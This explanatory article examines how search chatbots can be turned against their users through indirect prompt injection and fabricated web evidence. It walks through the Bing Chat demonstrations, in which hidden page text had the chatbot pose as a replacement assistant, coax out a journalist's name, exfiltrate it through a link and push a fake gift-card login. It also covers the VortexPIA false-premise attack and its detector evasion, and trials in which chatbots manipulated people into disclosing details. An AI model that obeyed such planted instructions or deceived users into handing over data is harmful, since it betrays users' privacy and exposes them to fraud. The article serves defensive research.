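# How search chatbots can be used to collect personal data and spread fraud

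## How does a search chatbot turn web pages into an answer?

A search chatbot is a chatbot or search engine whose language model answers questions using web pages it looks up when someone asks. ChatGPT, Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude can all work this way. So can Google Search, which often places an AI-written summary, called an "AI Overview", above its ordinary results. Some products also offer a deep-research agent, a search chatbot that runs many searches for one question and writes a report with citations. Anyone can publish a web page, so anyone can write part of what these systems read. Criminals can use this to collect a user's name, email address or card number, or to steer the user to a fake shop, login page or support line.

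Large numbers of people now search this way. In August 2026, 77% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they came across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, according to Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*. The share who saw them often or extremely often was 59%, up from 45% in 2025, though some of that rise may come from people noticing the summaries more. Seeing a summary is also not the same as reading it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 60% read the summaries and 42% used chatbots to search for information. For Britain there is an older figure from the consumer organisation Which?: more than half of 4,189 UK adults used AI to search the web in September 2025, as reported by Laughlin, in *Can you trust AI?*

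### From question to answer

Suppose a customer asks a search chatbot where to log in to their bank. The first step is deciding whether to search the web, which the model usually does itself. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a page of developer documentation, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information, including details about a particular organisation that might have changed, and answers from memory when the request draws on stable knowledge. A bank's login address could plausibly count as either kind of information.

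If the model does search, it writes its own queries. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries, sends them to outside search companies, and may follow up with narrower ones after the first results come back. The rewriting can draw on the user's approximate location and on details saved from earlier conversations. Google's guide for website owners describes a similar step called "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related queries at once. A question about a weedy lawn, for example, also produces searches for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. For the bank customer, the queries might pair the bank's name with "login", "online banking" or "customer support". An outsider can guess these queries, and *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues,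 2026) assumes an attacker who does so and prepares pages for both the main question and the follow-up searches that a model is likely to run.

The search engine then returns a ranked list. According to Chen and colleagues, the model receives each result as a web address, a title, a snippet (the short extract shown with a search result) and, where available, the text of the page. For about 30% of the genuine results that they stored for their tests, paywalls and blocks on automated reading left the model with no page text beyond the snippet.

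An outsider has the most influence at this stage. The owner of a page chooses its address and title, and writes the description from which a search engine may take the snippet. *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker on a small budget who can buy domain names, build websites and post on public platforms. Such an attacker can also edit Wikipedia, although other editors would probably undo the change, and can use search engine optimization (SEO), the practice of raising a page in search rankings. The attacker that Chen and colleagues assume cannot alter the ranking algorithm, does not control government or university domains, and never sees the instructions that the chatbot's operator has given the model. Google's AI features also use the same index, ranking and spam-blocking systems as ordinary Google Search, so an attacker's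 page can reach the model only if those systems don't reject it.

Next, software reduces each page to plain text. This text may differ from what a visitor sees, since a page's code can hold comments, invisible characters and blocks of text that a browser never displays. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) found in *Not what you've signed up for* that text invisible to the person viewing a page could still affect the chatbot reading it. Outsiders control all the text on their own pages, visible or not, but only their own contributions to sites with user-generated content, meaning pages that the public can add to, such as Reddit threads. In newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, the model also writes and runs a small program that discards irrelevant material before the rest enters its context window, the text it works from. Anthropic added this step to reduce irrelevant text and cost.

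The system combines the remaining text with the user's question in a single input, and the model uses all of it to write its answer. Luo and colleagues divide a typical response into the answer, the references (links placed after particular paragraphs or items) and the sources (the full list of pages the system opened, which users usually have to click to see). An outsider's page can therefore supply the wording of an answer, the link beneath it, or both. The link matters most to someone who wants to log in to a bank.

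A chatbot can repeat these steps. According to Anthropic, a question about a single fact takes one to three searches, and a comparison of several things takes ten or more. Text from the first round can shape the queries of the next, so a planted page may affect which other pages the chatbot finds. Greshake and colleagues saw a chatbot run further searches for evidence that supported a planted instruction. A deep-research agent reads far more pages for each question, so a stranger's page has more chances to be among them.

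### The same question with altered results

Luo and colleagues put the whole problem into two lines:

M(Q ‖ S(Q)) = R

M(Q ‖ S′(Q)) = R′

Q is the user's question, and S(Q) is what the search engine returns for it. The sign ‖ means the system joins the two texts end to end. M is the model, and R is the answer it writes. In the second line, an attacker has published something that changes the search results from S(Q) to S′(Q), so the model writes R′ instead of R. M and Q are the same in both lines. The attacker has not broken into the chatbot or touched the user's device, and the user has asked an ordinary question.

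The formula leaves out the query writing and the repeated searches, but it separates two steps that are easy to confuse. The attacker must first get a page into the results, which turns S into S′. The page must then change the answer, which it may not do, because a model can read a planted page and ignore it. Researchers usually report success at the second step as an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Some experiments skip the first step. Chen and colleagues, for instance, insert the attacker's page directly into the results. Their success rates apply to cases where the model has already received such a page, so an attacker on the open web would succeed less often.

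Search results can be poor even when nobody has planted pages for the chatbot to find. In September 2025, Which? asked six AI tools how to claim a British tax refund. Laughlin reports that ChatGPT and Perplexity both linked to the free government tool, but also to firms that charge for the service. Laughlin describes these firms as notorious for high fees.

### Why a model can obey a web page

Most software keeps commands and data apart. A database that uses the query language SQL can accept a customer's name through a channel that guarantees it will never treat the name as a command, whatever characters it contains. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no such channel. A model receives the operator's rules, the customer's question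 and the text of eight web pages as one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts which token is likely to come next.

Developers train models to act on requests in this input. A sentence on a web page phrased as a request looks much like one from the user, so the model may act on it. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter meant the CV as material to judge, but the model may follow the hidden line as an instruction.

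Developers can label retrieved text as data and train models to give it less weight than the user's words. This makes a model less likely to follow instructions in that text, but doesn't rule it out. David C regards such measures as an attempt to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that doesn't make one. He thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fix this problem as completely as programmers fixed SQL injection.

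### Injected instructions, fabricated evidence and invented addresses

An outsider can turn R into R′ in two ways. The first is indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that a model will read, so that it obeys someone other than its user. It is called "indirect" because the attacker never types anything into the chat. In the bank example, a page about online banking might contain a hidden instruction to ask for the customer's name and account number before giving the link.

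The other method is fabricated evidence, meaning false claims, reviews or sources that contain no instructions but mislead the model about what to recommend. An attacker might publish a help article, a forum post and a fake news story that all give the same false address for the bank's new login page. A firm boundary between commands and data would not stop this, because the model correctly treats the pages as information, but the information is false. Chen and colleagues point out that a model may reject a planted instruction and still include a planted falsehood in its answer.

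Either method depends on the chatbot finding the page. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of writing or altering web content so that search chatbots retrieve, cite or recommend it. Much of it is ordinary marketing, but fraudsters can use the same techniques. Google tells website owners that many GEO "hacks" do not work on its search engine and that seeking inauthentic mentions around the web helps less than people suppose. It also considers it a breach of its spam policy to create separate pages for every likely query when the main aim is to manipulate AI answers. Google has its own reasons to discourage these practices, and it gives no figures to support this advice.

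The two main harms to the user are data collection and fraud. Greshake and colleagues, who demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023, list them as separate threats. In data collection, the attacker wants information about the user. The chatbot may coax it out of them, or it may already be in earlier messages. The attacker then needs a way to move it out of the conversation, which is called exfiltration. In fraud, the attacker wants the user to act on a falsehood. Often this is phishing, which means posing as a trusted organisation to obtain passwords, payment details or money. A chatbot under an attacker's influence can recommend a phishing site as genuine, or ask for the password directly, which combines the two harms. Fabricated evidence is better suited to fraud, because a page that contains no instructions is unlikely to make a chatbot ask for a card number. It can still lead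 the chatbot to send the user to a website that does.

Some bad links involve neither method, because the model has made them up. A model that predicts likely text can produce a plausible web address that appears on no page it has read. When Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, collected 1,517 references from nine chatbots in July 2025, they needed a rule for scoring references that did not exist or led to error pages. A model can invent an address even when S(Q) is clean, or when no search has taken place. An invented login address is harmless until somebody registers it and puts up a copy of the bank's page. Comparing the link with the retrieved pages would expose an invented address but not a planted one, which does appear in the results.

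### Why people check one answer less than a list

A list of search results shows the bank's own site alongside competing sites, and the customer can compare addresses before choosing one. A chatbot makes that choice before the customer reads anything. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), which draws on 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025, found that AI results varied less than traditional ones in every category of information.

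People seldom open the sources cited in an AI answer. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults through March 2025. About 18% of the participants' Google searches produced an AI Overview, and people clicked a source cited in the overview on only 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits when there was an overview and 15% when there was not. They also stopped browsing altogether on 26% of visits with an overview and 16% without. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for the wording of the query and each person's habits. The data are observational, so they cannot establish that the overviews caused the behaviour. The team also collected the results pages in April, after the searches, so a few of the overviews may have differed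 from what people saw.

Ouyang and Narechania found something similar when they asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from the nine chatbots. The students checked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, the most, but clicked only about 12% of its references. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were poor. Twelve students are too few to estimate a reliable click rate, but they had been told to assess accuracy, which should have made them more careful than usual.

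Links can make people trust an answer even if they never open them. *The Rise of AI Search* describes a large experiment in which adding references raised trust in AI search results even when the references were wrong or made up. The effort of checking an answer probably matters too. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a comparison of tools for checking AI answers, participants relied on the AI more when they had an explanation written by a language model than when they had only the source document. For answers that combined several pieces of information, the researchers suggest that people may prefer to accept the easy answer when checking it is hard. In the Which? survey, about half of AI users trusted the information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, as did two thirds of frequent users.

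Most of these searchers want a fact and can leave once they have read the answer, but the bank customer has to follow the link to log in. Low click rates therefore don't protect this customer, who opens the link the chatbot has chosen and could check it only by first looking up the bank's address somewhere else.

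## How was a search chatbot first made to ask users for personal details?

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and users soon tried to get it to break its rules. A Stanford student named Kevin Liu got it to reveal Microsoft's instructions and its internal codename, Sydney, according to Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*. Liu was both the attacker and the user, since he typed the requests into the chat himself. Greshake and colleagues asked what would happen if a stranger put the instructions in a web page and the user was the victim. They described their demonstrations as the first examples of such attacks.

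### A week of mock applications

The idea came from Kai Greshake and Christoph Endres of sequire technology, a German IT company. In mid-February they took it to researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security. One of the researchers, Sahar Abdelnabi, said in CyberWire's *A dark side to LLMs* (2023) that the group ran its experiments and wrote the paper within a week. They could not yet use Bing Chat in Germany, so they built imitations of the products they expected to appear.

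These mock applications were small chat programs built around an OpenAI model, at first a version of GPT-3 and later GPT-4. An opening message to the model listed its tools, such as web search, email and a memory for notes. When the model called a tool, the program returned text the researchers had prepared, so nothing reached a real website or inbox. They also set the model's "temperature", which controls how random its word choices are, to zero so that others could reproduce the results.

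In one test, the user asks when Albert Einstein was born. The model searches and receives a prepared copy of Einstein's Wikipedia page, which contains a short instruction in a comment hidden from visitors. The instruction makes the model search for a particular keyword, which returns a longer instruction from the attacker. The model then gives the correct date of birth in a pirate accent. The accent is a harmless sign that the attack worked, and Abdelnabi says the same method could make the model ask for personal information. Greshake writes in *The Dark Side of LLMs* that a two-stage attack of this kind could work when the attacker controlled less than 2% of the text the model read.

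When the first version of the paper came out, the researchers did not know whether the attack would work as well on models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. Developers had begun to use this method, which steers a model towards the answers people prefer by using their ratings. The group gained access to Bing Chat soon after releasing the paper, and a demonstration was online by 1 March 2023, when the software developer Simon Willison linked to it in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* and called it a "really clever attack" (Willison, 2023). In April, Abdelnabi said that most of the attacks worked on Bing Chat, and much better than they had on the older model.

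### Invisible text on an open page

Microsoft's Edge browser could show Bing Chat in a sidebar. Users could turn on a setting that let the chatbot read the page on screen, for instance to summarise it. The researchers wrote a web page, saved it on their own computer, and put an instruction in a code comment, which the browser would not display. For the public demonstration, they used text with a font size of zero, which is also invisible. They then opened the page in Edge and started chatting.

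Greshake's *Turning Bing Chat into a Data Pirate* describes an attack that needed only an ordinary conversation while the page was open in the browser, even if the user never mentioned the page. Greshake told Vice that Bing inserted some of the current tab's content when a sidebar conversation began. He added that the attacker didn't need to own the page, because a comment on someone else's site could contain the same text.

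The hidden text imitated a system message stating that the usual assistant was out of order and that a replacement with a secret aim had taken over. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed text like this, but accepted it from a web page. Greshake, who could not see Microsoft's code, inferred that a separate filter checked what users typed and what the chatbot wrote, but not the pages it read.

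The researchers sorted the possible harms into six categories they adapted from existing lists of computer threats. Some of the attacks required abilities that Bing Chat lacked, such as sending email, so the researchers tried those only on the mock applications.

| Threat | Examples the researchers demonstrated | Where they tested them |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Learning the user's real name and passing it on | Bing Chat and a mock application |
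| Fraud | A false prize that requires the user to log in | Bing Chat |
| Malware | A harmful link presented as a browser update; an email that spreads itself to every contact | Bing Chat for the link, a mock application for the email |
| Intrusion | Fetching new orders from the attacker's server; saving an instruction in long-term memory | Mock applications |
| Manipulated content | False summaries, suppressed news sources, hidden advertising | Bing Chat |
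| Availability | Answers that time out or contain no text | Bing Chat |

The researchers also tried to influence GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code. Their planted text worked in small examples but was much less effective in larger programs.

### The name, the journalist, the gift card and the order

The first target was the user's real name. In the public demonstration, Bing Chat had hidden instructions to obtain it, and apologised in a pirate accent that the regular chat was offline because of technical difficulties. Once it had the name, it was to add the name to the address of a link and suggest that the user open the link, which would send the name to the attacker. Innocent-looking wording could hide the address. Greshake and colleagues imagined a government planting such instructions on a site that whistleblowers, or journalists working on a sensitive subject, were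 likely to visit, in order to identify them.

One session they published follows this pattern. A researcher, playing the user, asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered and then asked whether the user had any plans. The user replied that they only had work, and the chatbot asked what kind. When the user said they were a journalist, it asked what topics they covered and whether they wrote under a pen name or their real name.

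The user later shared an article and the name John Smith. Bing Chat thanked him for his trust and said it had found an exclusive website about the "protopia movement", which he could enter with a code it had generated from his name. When he asked what the link was, it described a secret online community where he could meet like-minded journalists and advance his career. It urged him to click and enter the code.

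In the gift-card demonstration, a search engine's own chatbot delivered an ordinary phishing message. The hidden text contained instructions to convince the user that they had won a $200 Amazon gift card and had to log in through a link to claim it. Bing Chat did so and told the user to hurry because the offer was valid only for a limited time. The link could lead to a copy of Amazon's login page. The researchers noted that the chatbot could instead ask for the password in the conversation and pass it on inside a link, as it had done with the user's name.

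In another demonstration, according to MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023), Greshake hid text on a website he had made and visited it in Edge. Bing Chat then wrote as though a Microsoft employee were selling discounted Microsoft products, and tried to get the user's card details. Vice describes what appears to be the same demonstration, in which the chatbot said it would place an order for the user and so needed a credit card. Vice adds that an attacker could also have it ask for a name and email address.

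Other people soon adapted the method. Greshake reports that Roman Semenov made a version in which Bing Chat had the user open their bank's website and then guided them through a transaction.

### What the attacker left to the model

Greshake and colleagues concluded that an attacker might need only to state a goal and could leave the method to the model. In the journalist's session, they say, the instruction was to persuade the user without raising suspicion, with no technique or topic specified. The chatbot came up with the career advice and the secret community on its own. In another test, they told it only to get the user to follow a link, and it presented the link as an urgent security update for Edge. It also hurried the winner of the gift card without being told to.

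The instructions printed in the paper's appendix specify a good deal in advance, so "only a goal" is a slight overstatement. The instruction for obtaining the user's name explains how to build and disguise the link, and the gift-card instruction gives the prize and the amount. The model wrote the conversation, including questions that followed from the user's last answer and a pitch that fitted his profession. A phishing email cannot adapt in this way, because the criminal writes it before the victim replies.

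Preparing the attacks took little skill. The researchers say their instructions often worked on the first attempt, and that they left in the spelling and grammar mistakes to make this point.

They also found that the goal usually lasted for the rest of the conversation. If the user did not give a name when first asked, Bing Chat could ask again later. Greshake found that the hidden instruction stayed in effect even when the user moved to other websites and tabs. To remove it, the user had to reset the chat on a page that did not contain the instruction.

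According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the model received the recent conversation along with each new message. This included its own earlier replies, which it had written in the role that the attacker assigned. Greshake and colleagues suspected that these replies helped to keep the manipulation going. As a result, the chatbot can ask for a card number when the page that caused the request is no longer on screen, and the user sees no sign that the two are connected.

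### How far the demonstrations can be trusted

The researchers staged all of these conversations, writing the hidden text, opening the page and playing the user themselves. No member of the public lost any data. PromptRiskDB's *Indirect Prompt Injection Threats*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classes the case as an "exercise". The demonstrations prove that a commercial search chatbot could behave this way, but they don't measure how often it would.

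The paper gives no attack success rate. It reports that the attacks "often" worked in Bing Chat's different modes and that the goal persisted "in most cases", but not how many sessions the researchers ran. The researchers explain that a rate would be hard to define for a long conversation, since it would depend on what the user asked first and how convincing the chatbot remained in later replies, and they left that work to others. The published screenshots probably show the better results, and the researchers acknowledge that the model sometimes asked for information or pushed a link blatantly.

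Members of the group later gave different accounts of how many of the attacks had worked on systems such as Bing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Compromising LLMs*, their slides for a security conference, that all of them had worked as predicted. Abdelnabi had earlier said "most", which fits the paper better because the self-spreading email and the poisoned memory ran only in mock applications.

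There was also no comparison group of similar chats without hidden text on the page. Nobody can therefore tell how unusual it was for Bing Chat to ask a user about their plans or job, since a chatbot might ask such questions anyway. This matters less for the link and the gift card, because the web address and the prize both came from the hidden text.

A bigger limitation is that most of the injections didn't depend on the attacker's page appearing in search results. The user had already opened the page and allowed Bing Chat to read it. A real attacker would need to lure someone there, perhaps by email or social media, or get the page to rank for a likely query. The researchers avoided testing search ranking on Bing because that would have meant publishing a working attack where other people's chatbots could find it. Their Einstein test imitated a search, but the program always returned the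 planted page.

Some evidence from outside the experiment suggests that instructions on a web page could also reach the chatbot through search. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, added white text to his public biography page asking Bing to include the word "cow" in its output. MIT Technology Review reports that the system later generated a biography of him which said that he had unfortunately won no awards for his work with cows. Because his page was public and the answer was about him, the system probably found the text through search.

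Greshake reports that Bing Chat also began to imitate the attack, and tried to obtain the user's name, when it found the Vice article about his demonstration. He says the article contained no injection, but it quotes several lines of the hidden instruction, so the model may have followed those. Both cases involved a very specific subject, so the search would have had few other pages to choose from.

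At least the open-page route worked for more than one team. Besides Semenov, the entrepreneur Cristiano Giardina built a site whose hidden text brought back the chatbot's "Sydney" persona in the sidebar, according to Popular Science's *Cybersecurity experts are warning about a new type of AI attack*.

### What Microsoft changed

The researchers informed Microsoft, OpenAI and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Microsoft told Vice that it was taking "appropriate action", that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge, and that customers should be careful about giving out personal information. It also stopped Bing Chat from reading pages on github.io, which hosted Greshake's demonstration. This disabled the public copy, but on 21 March 2023 Greshake was telling readers to download a similar page and open it from their own computers, where the technique still worked.

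In April Microsoft published an account of Bing Chat's safeguards. They included a login requirement to discourage abuse, a limit on the number of exchanges in each chat, and classifiers (models that sort text into categories) to flag harmful material in users' messages and the chatbot's replies. The account does not mention instructions hidden in web pages. Most of these measures deal with a user who misbehaves or a model that goes wrong by itself. The limit on exchanges might have cut some manipulated conversations short, but a chatbot can ask for a card number in its first reply. Microsoft introduced the limit because very long chats became repetitive or inconsistent in tone.

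Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led Microsoft's AI security work, told MIT Technology Review that month that there was "no silver bullet". He did not comment on whether his team had found evidence of indirect prompt injection before the launch.

In June 2023 Microsoft told the security researcher Johann Rehberger that it had fixed a flaw through which Bing Chat could leak data by loading an image, according to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*. By July 2024 Bing had also told website owners that a page attempting prompt injection on its language models could lose its ranking or be removed from search results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024). This rule addresses prompt injection through search results, which the 2023 experiments had not tested.

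By July 2025 Microsoft's position had changed considerably since its first statement about a preview version of Edge. Microsoft (2025), citing Greshake and colleagues, called indirect prompt injection an inherent risk of modern language models. It said it designs its products assuming that some injections will succeed, and tries to prevent the resulting harm. Among other measures, it blocks certain untrusted links. This is directly relevant to the demonstration that put the user's name in a link, but it would not by itself prevent a chatbot from asking for the name. In February 2026 Microsoft was still adding protections to Copilot, the successor to Bing Chat.

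### Tests on newer products

Researchers have since tested related attacks on other search chatbots. According to the encyclopedia article *Prompt injection*, The Guardian reported in December 2024 that hidden text on web pages could manipulate ChatGPT's search tool.

The security company Tenable later examined the step that Greshake and colleagues had avoided. According to its report, reproduced by ThreatCluster, the team could already inject instructions when a user told ChatGPT to visit a particular site, and they wanted to know whether they could also reach someone who had only asked a question. They created websites on obscure subjects, including one with humorous information about their own team, the LLM Ninjas. When they asked ChatGPT about the team, the site turned up. This was a much easier test than getting a false page into the results for a well-known bank, because such an unusual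 name has almost no competing pages.

Willison (2026) describes a more recent attack, on Anthropic's Claude, which extracted personal details like those Bing Chat had asked for: a user's name, home city and employer. The planted pages gave Claude links to follow, whereas the Bing demonstrations relied on questioning the user. The attackers showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder for anyone else to notice. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and has since fixed it by stopping Claude's page-reading tool from following links in the pages it reads.

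## Do people hand over their details when a chatbot asks?

In the Bing Chat demonstrations, the researchers played the victim themselves, so their sessions could not show how anyone else would have answered. A planted page can collect a user's phone number only if the model asks for it and the user provides it. Researchers have since studied these two steps separately. One team gave planted text to six models, and another tested twelve chatbots, most of them built to extract personal details, on 502 people.

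### Getting the model to ask

Models often refuse a direct instruction to collect private information from a user. *VORTEXPIA* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that avoids this refusal by using a false premise. The attacker cannot change the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, and can only add text to outside material that the model reads. The added text says that the user has already supplied certain details of the attacker's choosing, lists invented values for them, and tells the model to collect them again. The model then treats the request as a repeat of something the user has already agreed to.

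The researchers tried the attack on six models released in 2024 and 2025. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, were reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The others were Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2. The users' questions came from three collections of maths problems and one of multiple-choice questions on cryptography. The system prompt forbade the model from asking for private information.

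The attack did best on Qwen2.5-72B, with an "attack success rate" of 90.9%. Across the models, it scored about 2.4 times as high as older methods. The rate is an average mark, not the share of cases in which the attack worked. Two models, one of which was also among the six under attack, marked each response between 0 and 1 for how many private questions it contained, how sensitive they were and how likely a user was to answer, though no users actually answered them.

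The marks also depend heavily on the judge. When Cui and colleagues attacked DeepSearch, an open-source application for complex questions, one judge's marks averaged 97.75% and the other's 65.75%. The judge that gave the higher marks was Qwen2.5-72B, which was also the model with the highest score, so it had helped to mark its own responses.

A simple count of how many listed items the model asked for gives firmer evidence. The researchers put up to 13 items on the list, including a home address, a bank card PIN and an email password. Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 asked for 87.2% of the 13 on average, or about 11. With lists of six or ten items, they asked for more than 90%.

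The operator's ban could fail even when a model's reasoning took it into account. In one published example, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning alternated between the ban and the planted text, repeatedly stated that it was stuck, and ended with a plan to ask only about medical history and physical activities. Its final answer instead asked for all five items on the list, including the user's name and phone number, under a heading about preserving privacy. Cui and colleagues found that larger models and those with stronger reasoning were generally more vulnerable, while smaller ones often refused to answer a prompt that contained the planted text.

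The attack also needs only a few sentences of planted text. It used about 54% fewer tokens than the older methods, which relied on role-play and step-by-step instructions.

Cui and colleagues tested two defences, the ban in the system prompt and a detector. The detector was another general-purpose model, used to rate its confidence that a text contained an injection. Its confidence averaged 99% for a crude injection with an instruction to ignore everything else, but only 45% for VortexPIA. They conclude that the attack evades detection effectively. The share of attacks the detector would catch depends on the confidence level at which an operator decides to block a text, so it can't be read from these averages. Cui and colleagues left defences designed for this attack to later work.

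### Twelve chatbots and 502 people

The best evidence on how users respond is a randomised trial by Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. They recruited 600 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept 502 after removing those who failed attention checks, barely used the chatbot or answered the questionnaire carelessly. Each participant talked to one randomly assigned chatbot about any subject they liked. Participants believed the study was about their experience of chatbots and learned its real purpose only at the end.

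Each of the twelve chatbots used one of four system prompts and one of three open models: Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 70 billion, or Mistral 7B. Between 40 and 45 people used each chatbot. The paper gives no date for the trial, but the newest commercial GPT-4 model at the time was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The benign chatbot had an ordinary system prompt telling it to converse with the user. The direct chatbot had to ask openly for personal information in every exchange. The user-benefit chatbot had to give a useful answer before asking, because earlier research suggested that people trade privacy for a service. The reciprocal chatbot did the same but also had to offer sympathy, tell short stories about other people's experiences, avoid judging the user and promise confidentiality. All three models refused to seek personal details when simply told to, so the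 researchers gave them the role of an investigator building a profile.

The researchers used NuExtract, a language model that extracts facts from free text, to count the items of personal information people disclosed in each conversation. It searched for 103 categories, from names to credit card numbers. One researcher also coded 60 conversations by hand, and the results agreed well with NuExtract's (Cohen's kappa was 0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Invented details counted the same as real ones because NuExtract could not verify them.

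| Strategy | Personal details obtained | Perceived privacy risk | Confirmed cases of false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Fewest | Lower | 3 |
| Direct | Most, level with user-benefit | Higher | 16 |
| User-benefit | Most, level with direct | Higher | 17 |
| Reciprocal | More than benign, fewer than the other two | Lower | 4 |

Most conversations with the benign chatbots yielded few or no personal details, so the share of people who disclosed anything is a clearer measure than a ratio between malicious and benign chatbots. With the larger Llama model, 39 of 40 people told the user-benefit chatbot something about themselves, and 40 of 43 told the reciprocal one. Zhan and colleagues say that more than 90% of people disclosed information to malicious chatbots, but that figure comes from only these two groups, which the researchers chose because those chatbots had been the most successful.

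For comparison with the two chatbot groups, another 50 participants saw a web form. It offered a more personal chat in return for optional details, and only 12 people (24%) filled in any of it. Three completed every box, all with false information. The chatbots got replies to 84% and 88% of their personal questions. The design may explain part of the difference, because the form had a button for continuing without giving any details, while someone in a conversation has to ignore or refuse the question.

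Most of the details people gave away were not very sensitive. Age, hobbies and country came up most often, followed by gender, nationality and job title. People mentioned health conditions and income less often, either because they were more careful with them or because the chatbots asked about them less. Some of the longer answers would still be useful to a fraudster. One participant who wanted honeymoon advice explained when and where the wedding would take place, how the couple had met and that their mother opposed the marriage.

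### Why the friendly chatbot seemed harmless

The reciprocal chatbots asked for personal details about as often as the other malicious ones, but people trusted them as much as the benign ones and found their questions just as relevant and justified. Nobody reported discomfort with them. People expressed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbots, and one participant felt "like I was being interrogated".

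Much of this seems to come from how well the questions fitted the conversation. One person asked a user-benefit chatbot for advice on changing jobs. After a question about awkward colleagues, it asked for the participant's name and age, and the participant had to repeat the request for advice. The reciprocal chatbots stayed on the user's concern, so a personal question looked like part of the help. One participant said the requests came in "a polite and kind manner" and that they "didn't really mind". A few people disliked the borrowed stories and called them inauthentic.

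The reciprocal chatbots also got more honest answers. Zhan and colleagues checked a sample of participants against Prolific's existing records and confirmed that 40 had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefit chatbot and only four to a reciprocal one. The main count includes false details, so it overstates the advantage of the direct and user-benefit chatbots. An attacker who wants to use the information might prefer the reciprocal chatbot, although it collected less.

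Research on other chatbots supports this. According to the review in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), human-like cues and sympathetic replies increase disclosure even among people who otherwise guard their privacy. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 US users in the summer of 2025. Almost all of them thought the chatbot's empathy was simulated, but its grasp of their situation and its practical help still led them to share sensitive information. Search chatbots routinely offer the same understanding and practical help.

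### Phone numbers and passwords

People seem to know that passwords are much more useful to a criminal than details such as hobbies, and to share them less. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey by Zufferey and colleagues in which 277 chatbot users reported what they shared. They commonly shared details about work and education, but rarely account credentials. However, the survey covers ordinary use, where there is no reason for a chatbot to press for a password.

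In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a chatbot tries to obtain a particular kind of information, such as financial details or "authenticating" information, which people use to prove who they are. In November 2024, 84 Chinese participants each held nine conversations on a website that imitated ChatGPT, with replies written by GPT-4o. The chatbot estimated how willing users were to share information and how precisely they answered, and adjusted its approach to match.

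The chatbot obtained authenticating information in 43.7% of conversations when it targeted that information, and in none when it had no particular target. One user who wanted help managing their time before exams gave a phone number after the chatbot offered personalised reminders. Another user saw the risk and withheld a personal ID number when the chatbot tried to get it.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Across all targets, the manipulative chatbots obtained the intended kind of information in 61.7% of conversations, but Zhang and colleagues give two different figures, 20.2% and 32.7%, for the version without these tactics. They also split 84 people among seven versions of the chatbot and two kinds of attack, which leaves about six for each combination. They did not check whether the details were true, although participants said afterwards that they had used real ones. The result still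 suggests that chatbots can obtain more than the mostly harmless disclosures Zhan and colleagues listed.

### From a malicious chatbot to a planted page

In both of these experiments with people, the chatbot itself was malicious. Zhan and colleagues had in mind a criminal who publishes a custom chatbot, for instance in OpenAI's GPT Store, and writes its system prompt. Those instructions apply throughout the conversation, and the criminal can connect the chatbot to an outside service that receives the answers. Someone who writes a web page has neither advantage. The page is one of several texts the chatbot reads, it may conflict with an operator's rule against asking for personal details, and the writer still needs a link or form to collect the answers.

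Getting a chatbot to keep asking for details could be a particular problem for the reciprocal strategy, which builds rapport over several exchanges. Even instructions in a system prompt did not always hold for that long. Mistral 7B usually asked for personal details in the first two or three rounds and then went back to answering questions. Bing Chat often kept to a planted goal for longer, but nobody measured how often.

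Only Cui and colleagues directly link the two halves. The older methods they used for comparison were the three malicious prompts from the trial, planted as outside text. The user-benefit prompt did best of the three, and the reciprocal one, which had seemed harmless to people, performed poorly. The scoring probably contributed, because it rewards a response for asking many sensitive questions at once, which the reciprocal strategy depends on avoiding. Still, the approach people trusted most has not yet been shown to work well as an injection.

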